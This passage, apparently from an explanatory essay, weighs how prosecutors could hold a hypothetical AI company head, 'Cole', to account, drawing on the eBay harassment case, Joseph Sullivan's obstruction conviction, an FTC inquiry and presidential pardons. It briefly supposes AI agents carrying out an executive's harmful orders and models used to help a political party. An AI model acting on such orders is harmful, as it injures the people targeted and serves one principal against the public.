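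Prosecutors also have trouble connecting a chief executive to what subordinates did. In 2019 eBay's security staff harassed a couple whose newsletter criticised the company, sending them live spiders and a bloody pig mask. Seven people pleaded guilty, and the head of the security team was sentenced to almost five years in prison. The chief executive, Devin Wenig, had written to a colleague about taking the woman down, but he said he knew nothing of the harassment, and prosecutors did not charge him. Cole could not plausibly claim ignorance if he typed his orders to an AI agent himself.

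The leader of an AI company might destroy the log of his orders or lie about it, and the intelligence cases suggest that prosecutors would have their best chance of convicting him for that. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach, and was sentenced to probation. The FTC's inquiry into AI companies therefore puts executives at legal risk even if it never finds a violation of consumer law, because deceiving the investigators is a crime.

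Federal prosecutions depend on a Justice Department that answers to the president, who can also issue pardons. In January 2025 Trump commuted the 18-year sentence of Stewart Rhodes, whom a jury had convicted of seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol. If Cole had used his models to help the president's party, he might reasonably hope for clemency too. But a president cannot pardon state crimes or cancel a private lawsuit, so California's prosecutors could still charge Cole, and his customers could still sue him.
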